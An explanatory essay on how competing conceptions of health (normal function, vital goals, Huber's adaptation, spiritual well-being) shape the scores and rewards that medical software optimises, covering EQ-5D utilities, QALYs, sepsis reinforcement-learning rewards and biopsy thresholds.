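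An ambitious athlete who never wins anything may be miserable, but it would be odd to call her unhealthy. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández take this objection to Nordenfelt's account from the philosopher Thomas Schramme in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* (2022). Nordenfelt can reply that vital goals are only those needed for minimal happiness, which excludes most ambitions, but some athletes may be unable to imagine even minimal happiness without winning. Casacuberta and colleagues prefer a shared list of basic human abilities with a minimum level for each, such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's, which includes bodily integrity and being able to play. Losing would not make the athlete unhealthy under such a list, but someone has to decide what goes on it, and they admit that "being able to play" is hard to quantify.

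In 2011 the Dutch general practitioner Machteld Huber and 13 co-authors proposed another definition of health, the ability to adapt and self-manage when facing physical, emotional or social challenges. They wanted old and chronically ill people to be able to count as healthy, which is close to impossible if health means complete well-being or the absence of disease. A system using this definition would have to maximise the patient's ability to cope. Huber and her colleagues later divided health into six areas, including bodily functions, daily functioning and a spiritual dimension, so that patients could choose which to improve.

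Lalumera reports that other researchers tested the resulting measure and found that it did not properly measure health. She considers the effect on inequality a more serious problem. Her example is a poor immigrant single mother who works nights as a cleaner despite chronic bronchitis and says she feels fairly well. A young man with a permanent job in northern Europe has the same illness, but he stays at home and says he can't manage. By Huber's definition, only the woman is healthy. But she keeps working because she has no choice, while he can rest because his country has decent sick pay.

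One reply is to use the definition only among people in similar circumstances. That might work for a clinic in a prosperous Dutch suburb, but it is little use for a chatbot that anyone can consult.

### One patient under five conceptions

Lalumera also discusses Huber's case of an elderly woman with a bad hip and an eye condition, who cared most about keeping her sight because she wanted to see her relatives. A few invented details make the conceptions easier to compare. Suppose she is 85 and can face only one treatment this year. Her hip is worse than that of almost any other woman her age, but she gets around the house with a walking frame. Her sight is slightly below average now and will become much worse over several years without treatment. A new hip would probably let her walk normally, and the eye treatment would probably keep her sight as it is. She could also decline both.

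| Conception | Quantity to maximise | Likely first choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal function | How well each part of her body works, compared with other women of her age | Hip replacement, because the hip is further below average | Finding that most hips are this bad at 85, or counting function over many years |
| Harmful dysfunction | Freedom from harm caused by dysfunctions, by her society's standards | Eye treatment, if people in general dread blindness more than immobility | A society that cares more about getting around without help |
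| Complete well-being | Physical, mental and social well-being together | Unclear, since either treatment could improve all three | The weight on each kind of well-being, or a new option such as moving in with her family |
| Vital goals | Her ability to reach the goals she needs for minimal happiness | Eye treatment, so that she can see her relatives | Different goals |
| Adapting and self-managing | Her ability to cope | Eye treatment, because she already copes with the hip | Signs that she would cope with poor sight too, which would favour neither treatment |

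Three of the conceptions probably favour the eye treatment, but for different reasons, so they can rank the options differently for another patient. A neighbour of the same age might have an identical hip and identical eyes, but no close family, and care most about her garden. If the system maximises the ability to reach vital goals, the hip replacement moves to the top of her list. If it maximises normal function or freedom from harmful dysfunction, both women get the same list, because neither depends on what a particular woman cares about.

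The last row of the table should worry a developer. If a woman manages bravely with a painful hip, the system would tend to rank her operation lower than it would for someone with the same hip problem who complains and struggles. Lalumera's cleaner would presumably fare badly under such a system.

Critics of Huber reply that nobody needs a new definition of health to reach the right answer for the woman with the bad hip. Her doctor could explain both treatments, hear that she cares most about her sight, and leave the hip untreated while still regarding it as diseased. The critics add that medicine already has a separate word, disability, for how much a condition limits someone in their own surroundings. This reply works well for a doctor who has time to talk, but a system that ranks her options before anyone has spoken to her cannot rely on that conversation, so its conception of health has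 more influence on what she sees.

### Why a finding of disease cannot rank treatments

The table's entry for normal function goes further than Boorse would. He holds that judging something to be a disease and judging that someone needs treatment are separate, and neither implies the other. Cowpox is a disease, but catching it during a smallpox epidemic could save a person's life. Short-sightedness is a disease that might keep a young man out of the infantry. Doctors also prescribe contraceptives and perform cosmetic surgery for people who have no disease.

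If the biostatistical theory is true and everyone accepts it, a system could correctly report that the 85-year-old has a diseased hip and a diseased eye. But it could not infer from this which one to treat first, or whether to treat either.

A developer might fill the gap by ranking treatments according to how far they bring the patient back towards normal. Boorse's theory gives this approach some support, since he observes that efforts to cure disease all share one goal, whereas efforts to improve on normal health have different goals. But many treatments, such as prostate surgery, repair one function and damage another. To decide whether the patient has moved closer to normal overall, the developer needs a way to weigh the repair against the damage.

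The theory offers only one way to compare functions, which is by how much each contributes to survival and reproduction. By that measure, the sex life of a 62-year-old who doesn't want more children would matter only for the children he might have, and pain would matter only when it interfered with some other function. No sensible developer would accept those weights, and Boorse doesn't ask anyone to. He thinks that what counts as freedom from disease is a factual question, but that how far anyone ought to pursue it depends on values.

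So even if the naturalists were entirely right about disease, the developer would still have to make nearly all the same value judgements. Their theory remains useful for stating what is wrong with the patient and what a treatment would repair.

### Choosing a conception for a purpose

Lalumera thinks philosophers should spend less time on what health really is and more on which concept of health to use for each purpose. She builds on conceptual engineering, a method in which people start from a goal, check whether the existing concept serves it, and propose a better concept if it doesn't. Her examples include astronomers' redefinition of "planet", which excluded Pluto.

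Her own addition, which she calls conceptual choice, requires people to evaluate the goal as well as the concept. She compares this to a company whose engineers may have built an excellent tool, but whose managers still have to ask who it is for and whether customers have more urgent needs. People choosing a definition of health should likewise ask whether its purpose is worth pursuing, how it compares with other purposes, and whether those promoting it have any right to decide.

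On this approach, different users can reasonably choose different conceptions of health. Epidemiologists often count people without disease because disease is relatively easy to measure. Huber's definition may suit research on ageing in rich countries, but a government that used it to study health inequalities could overlook people like the cleaner.

For a system that helps one patient choose between treatments, the best conception of health seems to be the ability to reach vital goals. The system is meant to improve that patient's life, and the case of the woman with the garden shows that a conception that ignores the patient's goals can fail to do this. An insurer that compares thousands of patients has a different purpose. If it used vital goals, people with demanding goals could claim more treatment than people who had learned to expect little, which seems unfair.

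Evaluating the purpose of adopting a conception of health can be uncomfortable. Huber has argued that her conception would reduce overtreatment. If a hospital adopted it to perform fewer operations, it would have to show that the number of operations fell and explain why this was good for the patients who did not have one.

Lalumera does not offer a formula for ranking purposes, and she accepts that the exercise may end with several conceptions in use. She says that clinicians, researchers, policymakers and patients all have a claim to take part, but does not settle who should. She cites a 2018 study in which people with less education tended to describe health as not being ill and being able to function, while people with more education talked about enjoying life and healthy habits. This is some reason not to leave the choice to developers, since most software teams belong to the more educated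 group and many of their users do not.

### Writing the choice down

People outside the team should be able to find out which conception of health it chose. Casacuberta and colleagues propose that teams publish a short "justificatory explanation" with each machine-learning system. In it, the team would state what it means by its key concepts, how that meaning guided the design, and why it thinks its decisions were justified.

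They use the example of an app that records snoring and warns people about possible health risks. A team that thinks of health as normal function would collect data on snoring, weight and age, and compare each user with the average. A team that thinks of health more broadly might decide that housing, diet and opportunities to exercise matter more than snoring, and might not build the app at all. Someone who examined the finished app's data or code could not easily tell that the team had faced this choice.

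The proposal would take little work, since a team could add a paragraph to the model card, a document that many developers already publish to describe a model's intended use and test results. Readers need to be able to see the team's reasons, but they don't have to agree with them. Casacuberta and colleagues respond to the objection that programmers are not philosophers by saying that they only want teams to state ideas that already guide their work.

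This is sensible, but a team could easily write a paragraph of good intentions that is hard to check. Casacuberta and colleagues concede that a team may give its reasons afterwards, and that these may not be its real reasons. A team could say that it understands health as the ability to reach one's goals, then train its system to maximise five-year survival. The statement should therefore be specific enough to compare with the outcome measure used to train the system. For the prostate ranking, it might read: "We count the spread of cancer, erectile dysfunction and urinary leakage as losses of health. We do not count worry. We compare the patient with his own condition before treatment, not with other men of his age. He decides how much each loss matters."

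Developers of a general chatbot may have no particular view of health to write down. In that case, they could at least say so and report which outcomes the chatbot tends to put first when they test it.

### Accepting less health for something else

A woman who gives a kidney to her brother has major surgery and gains nothing medically. Boorse maintains that medicine classifies her missing kidney as a disorder, while Wakefield considers it a harmless dysfunction. On either view, a system that ranked options only by their effect on her own health would put keeping both kidneys first, yet few people would call her unreasonable for donating one.

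The broader conceptions can account for her decision. If saving her brother is one of her vital goals, or if losing him would badly damage her social well-being, then giving up the kidney may make her healthier. This is a much broader use of "health" than usual. It also creates a practical problem, which critics of the WHO definition have pointed out since its early days. If everything that makes life go well is part of health, then all of life becomes a medical matter. A urologist who claimed to know what is best for a man's health would in effect be claiming to know what is best for him, and software that ranked options by their effect on his health would in effect be ranking them by what is best for him.

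The man of 62 who puts off surgery to look after his wife thinks he is risking some of his health for her sake, not trading one part of his health for another. A system with a narrower conception of health can describe his choice the way he sees it, provided that it labels its list accurately. The label should be "best for the outcomes we measured" rather than "best for you", because the ranking doesn't take his concern for his wife into account.

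Not everyone who accepts worse health does so freely. Lalumera's cleaner, who has bronchitis, also puts something ahead of her health, in her case work, but mostly because she can't afford to stay at home. A system that recorded this as a preference for work over health would wrongly treat an effect of her poverty as one of her values.

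## Turning a conception of health into a score

Software can't maximise "the ability to reach vital goals" until someone turns it into a quantity. For the 85-year-old who can have either her hip or her eyes treated, a developer would need a number for life with each problem, and a way to combine that number with the years she would live with that problem. Health economists' standard procedure is to describe a person's health with a short questionnaire, find a utility for that description, and multiply the utility by time. The choices they make in doing this can reverse a ranking, even when everyone agrees on the medical facts.

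### Describing health in five answers

The best-known questionnaire for this purpose is EQ-5D. It has one question on each of five dimensions: mobility, self-care (washing and dressing), usual activities (such as work, housework and leisure), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer of its two main versions, people choose one of five levels for each dimension, from no problems (level 1) to extreme problems or inability to do the activity (level 5). Their answers describe their health on the day they fill it in.

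The five answers make a code. Someone with the code 21232 has slight problems walking, none with washing or dressing, slight problems with usual activities, moderate pain, and slight anxiety or depression. The best state is 11111, the worst is 55555, and there are 3,125 possible codes.

Adding up the digits would not give a sensible score. Sengupta and Panda point out that when people report pain, tiredness or anxiety on a scale like this, only the order of the levels is meaningful. The step from slight to moderate pain may be much smaller than the step from severe to extreme. Adding the digits would also treat one level of pain as exactly as bad as one level of difficulty with washing, and there is no reason to believe that.

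EQ-5D doesn't fit any of the five conceptions of health exactly. A person with emphysema and no symptoms has a disease by Boorse's definition but would score 11111. The question on usual activities comes close to Nordenfelt's vital goals, but it covers all of a person's activities at once, and one may matter more to them than all the others together.

The questionnaire also has no question on sight, speech or sexual function. The 85-year-old's bad hip would show up under mobility and probably under pain. Her failing eyes would show up only if they stopped her doing things or made her anxious or depressed, which they hardly do yet. A system that relied on her answers today would tend to put the hip first, although she cares most about her sight. The 62-year-old man with prostate cancer has a similar problem, since EQ-5D doesn't have a question about erectile dysfunction.

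### The room for psychological health

A single question covers all of psychological health, and it combines anxiety and depression. If a man on monitoring stops being anxious about his cancer but becomes as depressed as he was anxious, his answer stays the same. Confusion, hallucinations and loneliness affect the score only if they lead a patient to report anxiety, depression or trouble with his usual activities.

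A physical problem can count several times in the score. A bad hip, for example, may affect a person's answers on mobility, self-care, usual activities and pain, while only one question covers mental health directly. Depression can also stop people working or washing, which reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

Researchers can give the single question a lot of weight when they calculate utilities, and the weight differs between countries. A large weight helps a patient whose depression lifts, though not one whose new medicine leaves him calm but emotionally numb, because none of his answers would change.

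Yu and colleagues list several other questionnaires that divide health differently, including the Health Utilities Index and the cancer questionnaire QLQ-C30. The Health Utilities Index would suit the 85-year-old better because it has separate sections on sight, speech, emotion and thinking. But a longer questionnaire takes more of a sick person's time, and researchers have to find utilities for many more combinations of answers.

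### Two ways to find a utility

To turn a code into a utility, researchers ask people what they would give up to avoid the health state it describes. Yu and colleagues describe two common methods.

In the time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state, such as life without natural speech, and offers the person ten years in it or a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at 8.5 years, the utility of life without natural speech is 8.5 / 10 = 0.85.

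In the standard gamble, a person chooses between ten years in a health state for certain and a gamble. With probability p, the gamble gives ten years in full health, and otherwise the person dies at once. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the expected utility of the gamble is (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p. The utility of the health state is therefore the value of p at which the person has no preference.

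The methods can give different scores for the same person. Suppose a woman would give up 2.5 of her ten years to keep her voice, so her time trade-off utility is 0.75. She is also terrified of dying immediately and refuses the gamble unless it offers at least an 85% chance of success, so her standard gamble utility is 0.85. She dislikes losing her voice just as much in both interviews, but the second score also includes her fear of the gamble.

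Fear of immediate death seems to be common among people facing a real operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of it. This is a reason to use the standard gamble when one option could kill the patient on the operating table, because the patient's attitude to that risk should count. When the options carry similar immediate risks, the time trade-off may better show how bad the patient thinks the health state itself would be.

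Nobody could sit through interviews about 3,125 states. Researchers instead ask a sample of people, usually members of the public, about a selection of states. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much each level of each dimension takes off the score. Economists call the resulting table a value set. Here is how one might work, with invented deductions for the code 21232:

| Dimension | Answer | Deduction |
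|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Slight problems | 0.05 |
| Self-care | No problems | 0 |
| Usual activities | Slight problems | 0.04 |
| Pain or discomfort | Moderate | 0.08 |
| Anxiety or depression | Slight | 0.05 |
| Utility | | 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 |

Value sets can go below zero because some people consider the worst health states worse than being dead. For a patient in such a state, a treatment that only prolonged life would lower the score.

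### From utilities to QALYs

Multiplying the utility by the years lived in that state gives QALYs, so ten years at 0.78 make 7.8 QALYs. If a treatment removed the moderate pain in the table above, the utility would rise to 0.86 and the total to 8.6. The gain of 0.8 QALYs would count as much as nearly ten extra months in full health.

The multiplication assumes that a year in a given state is worth the same however many such years come before it. But people may get used to a disability, or find that it wears them down.

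In an invented case of throat cancer, the ranking of two treatments depends on one utility. Surgery to remove the voice box would give a patient nine more years, without natural speech. Radiotherapy would give seven years with speech, each counted as 1. If u is the utility of life without natural speech, surgery scores 9u and radiotherapy scores 7. Surgery therefore scores higher only if u is above 7/9, or about 0.78.

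| Utility of life without speech (u) | Surgery (9u) | Radiotherapy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.65 | 7 | Surgery |
| 0.78 | 7.02 | 7 | Practically a tie |
| 0.60 | 5.40 | 7 | Radiotherapy |

The woman who gave two different answers would get a different ranking from each. Her time trade-off utility of 0.75 puts radiotherapy first, while her standard gamble utility of 0.85 puts surgery first. If a developer chose a method because it was quicker to program, that choice would also determine which treatment the system ranked first for her.

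The tipping point also depends on the medical facts. If surgery gave only eight years, u would have to exceed 0.875 for surgery to rank first. If radiotherapy left the patient with a sore, dry throat, so that each year counted as 0.9, surgery would rank first whenever u was above 0.70. So neither a patient's statement that losing her voice would be "pretty bad" nor a doctor's survival figures alone are enough to settle the ranking.

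The firefighters and executives in the 1981 study by McNeil and colleagues considered a realistic version of this choice. The cancer had stopped the vocal cords from moving but had not spread beyond the larynx. Surgery gave about a 60% chance of surviving three years, compared with 30 to 40% for radiation, yet about one in five participants seemed to prefer radiation.

A rough calculation shows how strongly that minority must have felt. If life with natural speech is worth 1 and life without it is worth u, and only the chance of being alive at three years is counted, surgery scores 0.6u and radiation scores between 0.3 and 0.4. Radiation scores higher only if life without natural speech is worth less than about half to two-thirds of life with it. Most of the volunteers evidently didn't think losing natural speech was that bad.

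Wise and colleagues criticised McNeil and colleagues for interviewing healthy people. They added that people with such a feared disease are often anxious or depressed, and that this will affect how they decide. A patient whose utilities are measured while depressed may put a low value on the years ahead, and a system would then rank treatments by an attitude that could change when the depression lifts.

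In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% of patients would have accepted a shorter life. That matches the one in five volunteers, but the two groups answered different questions. The patients answered a time trade-off, and a person might give up a few months of life to keep their voice but still refuse to halve their chance of being alive in three years.

Treatment has also improved since 1981. In a later trial by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, patients with advanced cancer of the larynx had either surgery or chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy. Two-year survival was 68% in both groups, and 64% of those who started with chemotherapy kept their larynx. When survival is equal, a patient no longer has to trade years of life for speech, although the other side effects still differ. A system with a good utility for speech could still give bad advice if its survival figures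 were out of date.

### When survival is the only outcome measure

A developer can avoid all these interviews by scoring treatments on survival alone. Hospitals record deaths reliably, and almost everyone wants to live. But this amounts to giving every living state a utility of 1. In the throat cancer case, surgery would always rank first because it offers nine years of survival rather than seven, even for someone who dreaded losing her voice. Psychological health would count only where it affected how long people lived.

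Pauker and McNeil (1981) criticised the two standard measures of their day, five-year survival and life expectancy, because neither reflects what patients prefer. Five-year survival also doesn't reflect when people die within the five years, or what happens to them afterwards. In an invented example, surgery for lung cancer kills 10 patients in 100 within a month and leaves 35 alive after five years, while radiotherapy kills none at first and leaves 25 alive after five years. Five-year survival favours surgery for everybody, but a man whose first grandchild is due in two months might sensibly prefer radiotherapy.

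In the 1978 lung cancer study, McNeil and colleagues found a similar result among real patients. When they combined the patients' attitudes with survival figures, radiotherapy appeared to be the better choice for several of them, even though surgery might offer better five-year survival.

### A sepsis system that learned from survival

Developers face the same choice when they write a reward for reinforcement learning. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example, the AI Clinician, which learned from hospital records. Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

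For each four-hour step of a patient's care, the AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses, based on 48 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and lost 100 if the patient had died. It got no reward at the steps in between.

The researchers trained the software on about 17,000 admissions and tested it on records of about 79,000 others. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the test records were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time if their doctors had followed the software. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses happened to be close to its suggestions.

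Other researchers doubted that this comparison showed much. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) built their own version in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the method scores a policy by how patients who were treated that way fared. People who got no drugs were mostly the healthiest, so giving no drugs scores very well.

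They argued that this didn't explain their own result, since the AI Clinician often recommended drugs. But a score can easily reward a policy because its patients were healthier to begin with. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to treat anyone.

Jeter and colleagues also favoured paying more attention to short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had chosen 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients". They had good reason, because trials had shown that doctors can improve a patient's blood pressure, urine output or oxygen level and still make death more likely in the long run. A system rewarded for good readings might do the same.

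Still, patients care about more than survival. The reward for survival is 100 points whether the patient walks out of hospital, leaves on permanent dialysis, or spends most of the 90 days on a ventilator. About one in ten patients in the training records had cancer, and some of them may have wanted comfort more than another round of intensive care, but their deaths count as complete failures.

### What later systems reward

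Even "survival" needs a definition. *medR* (2026), which presents a method for designing rewards automatically, compares its results with those of simpler systems that earn 100 points if the patient leaves intensive care alive. *medR* argues that a system should be scored only on outcomes it can control. If a death 60 days after discharge lowered its score, the system might wrongly learn that stabilising a patient and sending them home is a bad idea.

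Rewarding survival to the end of intensive care is a reasonable way to train software, but it misses many deaths. Of the patients in the AI Clinician's training data, 7.4% died in intensive care and 18.9% died within 90 days. About six in ten of the deaths within 90 days therefore happened after the patient had left intensive care, and this reward would have counted those patients as successes.

Other developers add rewards during treatment. Many use the SOFA score, a total from 0 to 24 that doctors use to rate how badly six organ systems are failing. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA because the score gives more useful feedback at each step than the final outcome does.

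One part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose, so a doctor who lowers the dose improves the score even if the patient is no better. Counting the dose makes sense for describing patients, since those who need more of the drug are usually sicker, but it could teach software to withhold the drug from a patient who needs it.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs*, which trains a language model to manage sepsis, combines several of these rewards. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is:

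reward = outcome + changes in organ failure and lactate − penalty for breaking guidelines

Survival adds 15 points to the score, and death subtracts 15. Each one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125 points. A rise in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, subtracts up to 2 points per step. Breaking a sepsis guideline subtracts 10 points.

These technical-looking numbers imply some surprising priorities. If lactate is measured in its usual units, a rise of 1 takes off about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise on the 24-point SOFA scale. The penalty for breaking a guideline is a third of the difference in points between surviving and dying. Before counting any changes in organ failure and lactate, a patient who survived because a doctor sensibly departed from the guideline would earn 5 points, while one who survived and whose doctor followed it would earn 15.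 The developers may have had good reasons, such as making training stable or stopping the software from suggesting something absurd. But a hospital that read only "rewards survival and guideline-consistent care" would not know how much each counted.

### Learning the score from doctors' notes

A reward can also come from what doctors write. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and grade each hospital stay from 1 to 5:

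1. The patient died after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to prevent.
2. The patient died after a long or largely irreversible illness.
3. The patient survived with severe lasting problems or was close to death.
4. The patient partly recovered.
5. The patient recovered well.

The researchers then paired stays with different grades and trained a reward R to give the better stay the higher total. The training assumes that

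probability that stay A is better than stay B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so the further apart the two rewards are, the more certain the preference. Because the reward depends on the patient's condition and treatment at each step, the software gets feedback throughout the stay and doesn't need the notes once it is in use.

The learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with days free of organ support, such as a ventilator or dialysis, was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for survival alone. Its correlation with death was a little weaker, at −0.57 compared with −0.64. Patients whose treatment was closer to the resulting policy's recommendations also tended to recover from shock sooner and receive less fluid and vasopressor. The policy did about as well on deaths as one trained on survival. Records from Amsterdam showed the same pattern, but less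 strongly.

The link with lighter treatment may arise because patients who get few drugs are often less ill to begin with. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how sick patients were at the start, but acknowledge that their analysis can't show that following the policy would cause a better recovery.

Their grades are a clear improvement on counting survivors, but they contain value judgements that patients might reject. A long death ranks above a sudden one. That may make sense to a doctor asking whether the hospital missed a chance to save someone, but many people would rather die quickly. The instructions to the language model say that a move to hospice, or a plan not to escalate treatment, strongly favours grade 3. A woman who asked for hospice care, got it and was at peace with her decision would therefore count as a poor result. None of the grades mentions a patient's state of mind, though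 people can leave intensive care anxious or depressed.

The training also requires a larger difference in reward when the grades are further apart. It treats the step from 2 to 3, which separates patients who died from those who survived in a terrible state, as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Like adding up EQ-5D digits, this assumes equal gaps between grades that only put the stays in order.

On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it reads notes the way doctors do. To find out whether former patients agree with the doctors, researchers would need a different study in which those patients graded the same stays.

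### The score inside a test result

Software that only reads scans still needs utilities if it outputs "do a biopsy" or "no further action", because it then applies the same kind of threshold, harm / (harm + benefit), as a program that recommends treatment.

Suppose two women have the same scan, and the software correctly puts the risk of cancer at 15%. Both give finding a real cancer a benefit of 9. The first woman considers an unnecessary biopsy a nuisance and gives it a harm of 1, so her threshold is 10% and she should have the biopsy. The second had a bad infection after her last biopsy and gives an unnecessary one a harm of 3, so her threshold is 25% and she should not have it.

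The philosopher Jonathan Birch and three colleagues, including the ethicist Kathleen Creel, used this kind of case in 2022 to argue against thresholds that programmers fix in advance. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) gives a plain account of their argument. A lower threshold means more false alarms and a higher one means more missed cancers. Patients differ in which mistake they fear more, so no single threshold is right for all of them. They describe three ways to use the probability that an AI system produces:

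- The software applies a fixed threshold and shows only the recommendation. The doctor may know neither the probability nor the threshold.
- The software shows the probability, and the doctor and patient decide whether it is high enough to act on.
- The software takes the patient's own values and attitude to risk, sets a personal threshold, and makes a recommendation to match.

Birch and his colleagues reject the fixed threshold and accept either of the others, as long as a human also reads the scan. (Stanford HAI reports that they favour only the version in which the doctor decides, but they accept both.) When they surveyed US patient-advocacy groups, most respondents were comfortable with AI only if a human reader was also involved, and most worried that software would hide uncertainty from them. People who join advocacy groups may have stronger views than other patients, but a large Dutch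 survey also found little support for letting AI read mammograms alone.

A hospital, or anyone else who knows a product's threshold, can work out the values behind it. Dividing the threshold by one minus the threshold gives the ratio of harm to benefit. At 10%, an unnecessary biopsy is one-ninth as bad as finding a cancer is good. At Stanford HAI's illustrative fixed threshold of an 80% likelihood of cancer, an unnecessary follow-up would be four times as bad as finding a cancer is good. Few patients would accept that ratio for a biopsy, but it might be defensible for a major operation on a cancer that grows very slowly.

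The calculation works only if the number on the screen is a probability. Some systems produce a score that rises with the likelihood of cancer but doesn't equal it, so a score of 15 might mean a risk of 5% or 30%. Birch and his colleagues also warn against false precision, and suggest giving a range when the training data are scarce or unrepresentative. If the range for the two women were 8% to 30%, it would include both their thresholds. Neither could then rely on the calculation alone, and another scan might help both more than a confident recommendation.

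Some patients have no view about false alarms or would rather not give one, and Birch and his colleagues accept that the personal version of the software must then use a sensible default threshold. The programmer still has to choose that default, but a patient who dislikes the result can change the threshold.

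## Spiritual well-being and religious conviction

The EQ-5D questionnaire covers pain and depression, but not whether patients find meaning in their lives or feel at peace with God. Some people care more about those things than about anything it covers. A developer could add them to the score as another part of health. This works for some of what people call spiritual, but it fails badly for some religious convictions, including the belief that one must refuse blood transfusions.

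### What researchers mean by "spiritual"

Health researchers mostly use "spiritual well-being" to mean a sense of meaning, inner peace, faith, and connection with other people, nature or a higher being, which is different from belonging to a religion. *French-language version of the World Health Organization quality of life spirituality, religiousness* defines spirituality as experiences in which people reach beyond themselves for meaning and purpose, with or without a religious tradition, and religiosity as a link with an organised group. A man can go to church every Sunday and get no comfort from it, while an atheist can find deep meaning in looking after her grandchildren.

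Spiritual health is harder to separate from psychological health, since depressed people often lose their sense of purpose. But a person can have one without the other. A nun may be terrified before an operation and never doubt her faith. A man whose antidepressant works well may sleep, eat and go to work, and still see no point in any of it.

### The attempt to change WHO's definition

Some member states have long wanted to add spiritual well-being to WHO's 1948 definition of health. Peng-Keller, Winiger and Rauch (2022) trace these efforts through WHO's records in *The Spirit of Global Health*. In 1984 the World Health Assembly, where all member states vote, passed a resolution on the "spiritual dimension" of health but did not change the definition. In 1997, after a proposal from Kuwait, the committee for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region asked for the spiritual dimension to be added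 to WHO's constitution.

Members of WHO's Executive Board who were already reviewing the constitution drafted a new definition. It appears in WHO's *Review of the Constitution and regional arrangements of the World Health Organization* (1997) and defines health as "a dynamic state of complete physical, mental, spiritual and social well-being". In January 1998 the Board voted 22 to none, with eight abstentions, to recommend it to the World Health Assembly.

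Members argued at length before the vote. The Dutch member asked why the group had proposed the change and how anyone would measure spiritual well-being. Others complained that the constitution would not specify what WHO should do about it. Timothy Stamps of Zimbabwe, who had helped draft the text, answered that it didn't specify this for social well-being either. He also insisted that spiritual well-being was a personal choice that no community should impose.

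The change needed a two-thirds majority in the Assembly and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of member states, which WHO's *Amendments to the Constitution* (1999) gives as 128 of 191. The Assembly never voted on it. The new definition came in a package with unrelated changes, such as penalties for countries that don't pay their dues. European governments and several others doubted that rewriting the constitution would improve WHO, and wanted to see what its new director-general would do first. The Assembly dropped the package in 1999, with a promise that the director-general would keep the matter under review. WHO still publishes the original definition.

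As Peng-Keller and colleagues stress, the World Health Assembly did not reject spiritual health, though a participant from the World Council of Churches remembers senior Western European staff at WHO vehemently opposing it. A developer therefore can't use WHO's definition to justify scoring spiritual well-being, or the failed amendment to justify leaving it out.

### Two questionnaires

WHO staff had more success with measurement. In 1998 they brought together health researchers and representatives of several religions to write questions that people of any faith, or none, could answer. National centres tested 105 questions and WHO kept 32, four for each of eight topics. These form the WHOQOL-SRPB, the part of WHO's quality-of-life survey that deals with spirituality, religiousness and personal beliefs. It covers the previous two weeks and uses a five-point scale, according to *Spirituality*,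 which used it to follow people through a Salvation Army treatment programme in New Zealand.

The FACIT-Sp is shorter, with 12 statements. Researchers developed it with American cancer patients, who rated each statement from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much). The table compares sample items from both questionnaires. The FACIT-Sp wording comes from the form that its publisher, FACIT, provides.

| Topic | WHOQOL-SRPB ("To what extent...") | FACIT-Sp |
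|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "do you find meaning in life?" | "I have a reason for living" |
| Peace | "do you have inner peace?" | "I feel peaceful" |
| Faith | "does faith give you comfort in daily life?" | "I find comfort in my faith or spiritual beliefs" |
| Connection | "does any connection to a spiritual being help you to tolerate stress?" | No separate part |

Several of these sound like questions about mood. *Evaluation of a Specialized Yoga Program for Persons Admitted to a Complex* notes that people with higher FACIT-Sp scores tend to report fewer mood problems. Alexander Moreira-Almeida and Harold Koenig, who research religion and health, made a similar complaint about the WHOQOL-SRPB. They argued that five of its eight topics, including meaning, peace and hope, can result from being religious but are not religious or spiritual in themselves. They gave the example of a committed Marxist,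 who might find great meaning and optimism in the coming communist society and would be offended to be called spiritual.

Marcelo Fleck and Suzanne Skevington, who worked on the questionnaire, replied that they wanted to know how people's beliefs affect their quality of life, not to measure how religious people are. They put "personal beliefs" in the name to include Marxists too. WHO's international data also give some support for treating the subject as separate, since only hope and inner peace were strongly associated with psychological health.

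Fleck and Skevington's reply justifies the questionnaire's name, but a system that ranks treatments would still double-count some benefits. Suppose a developer adds the FACIT-Sp to EQ-5D. If a treatment relieves a patient's anxiety, her scores improve on both EQ-5D's question about anxiety and the FACIT-Sp's "I feel peaceful", so the system credits the treatment twice for one change.

Using the parts separately would help. *A 3-factor model for the FACIT-Sp* (2008) tested whether the answers of 240 women who had survived cancer fell into three groups (meaning, peace and faith) rather than two, on the grounds that meaning is mostly a matter of thought and peace a matter of feeling. Later researchers have accepted this division. A developer could then leave out peace if the score already includes anxiety. *The Relationship Between Spiritual Well-Being and Fear of COVID-19 Among Cancer Patients*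 keeps the three parts separate for this reason, but warns that the questions about meaning may also overlap with psychological health, so it is less clear whether to leave meaning out.

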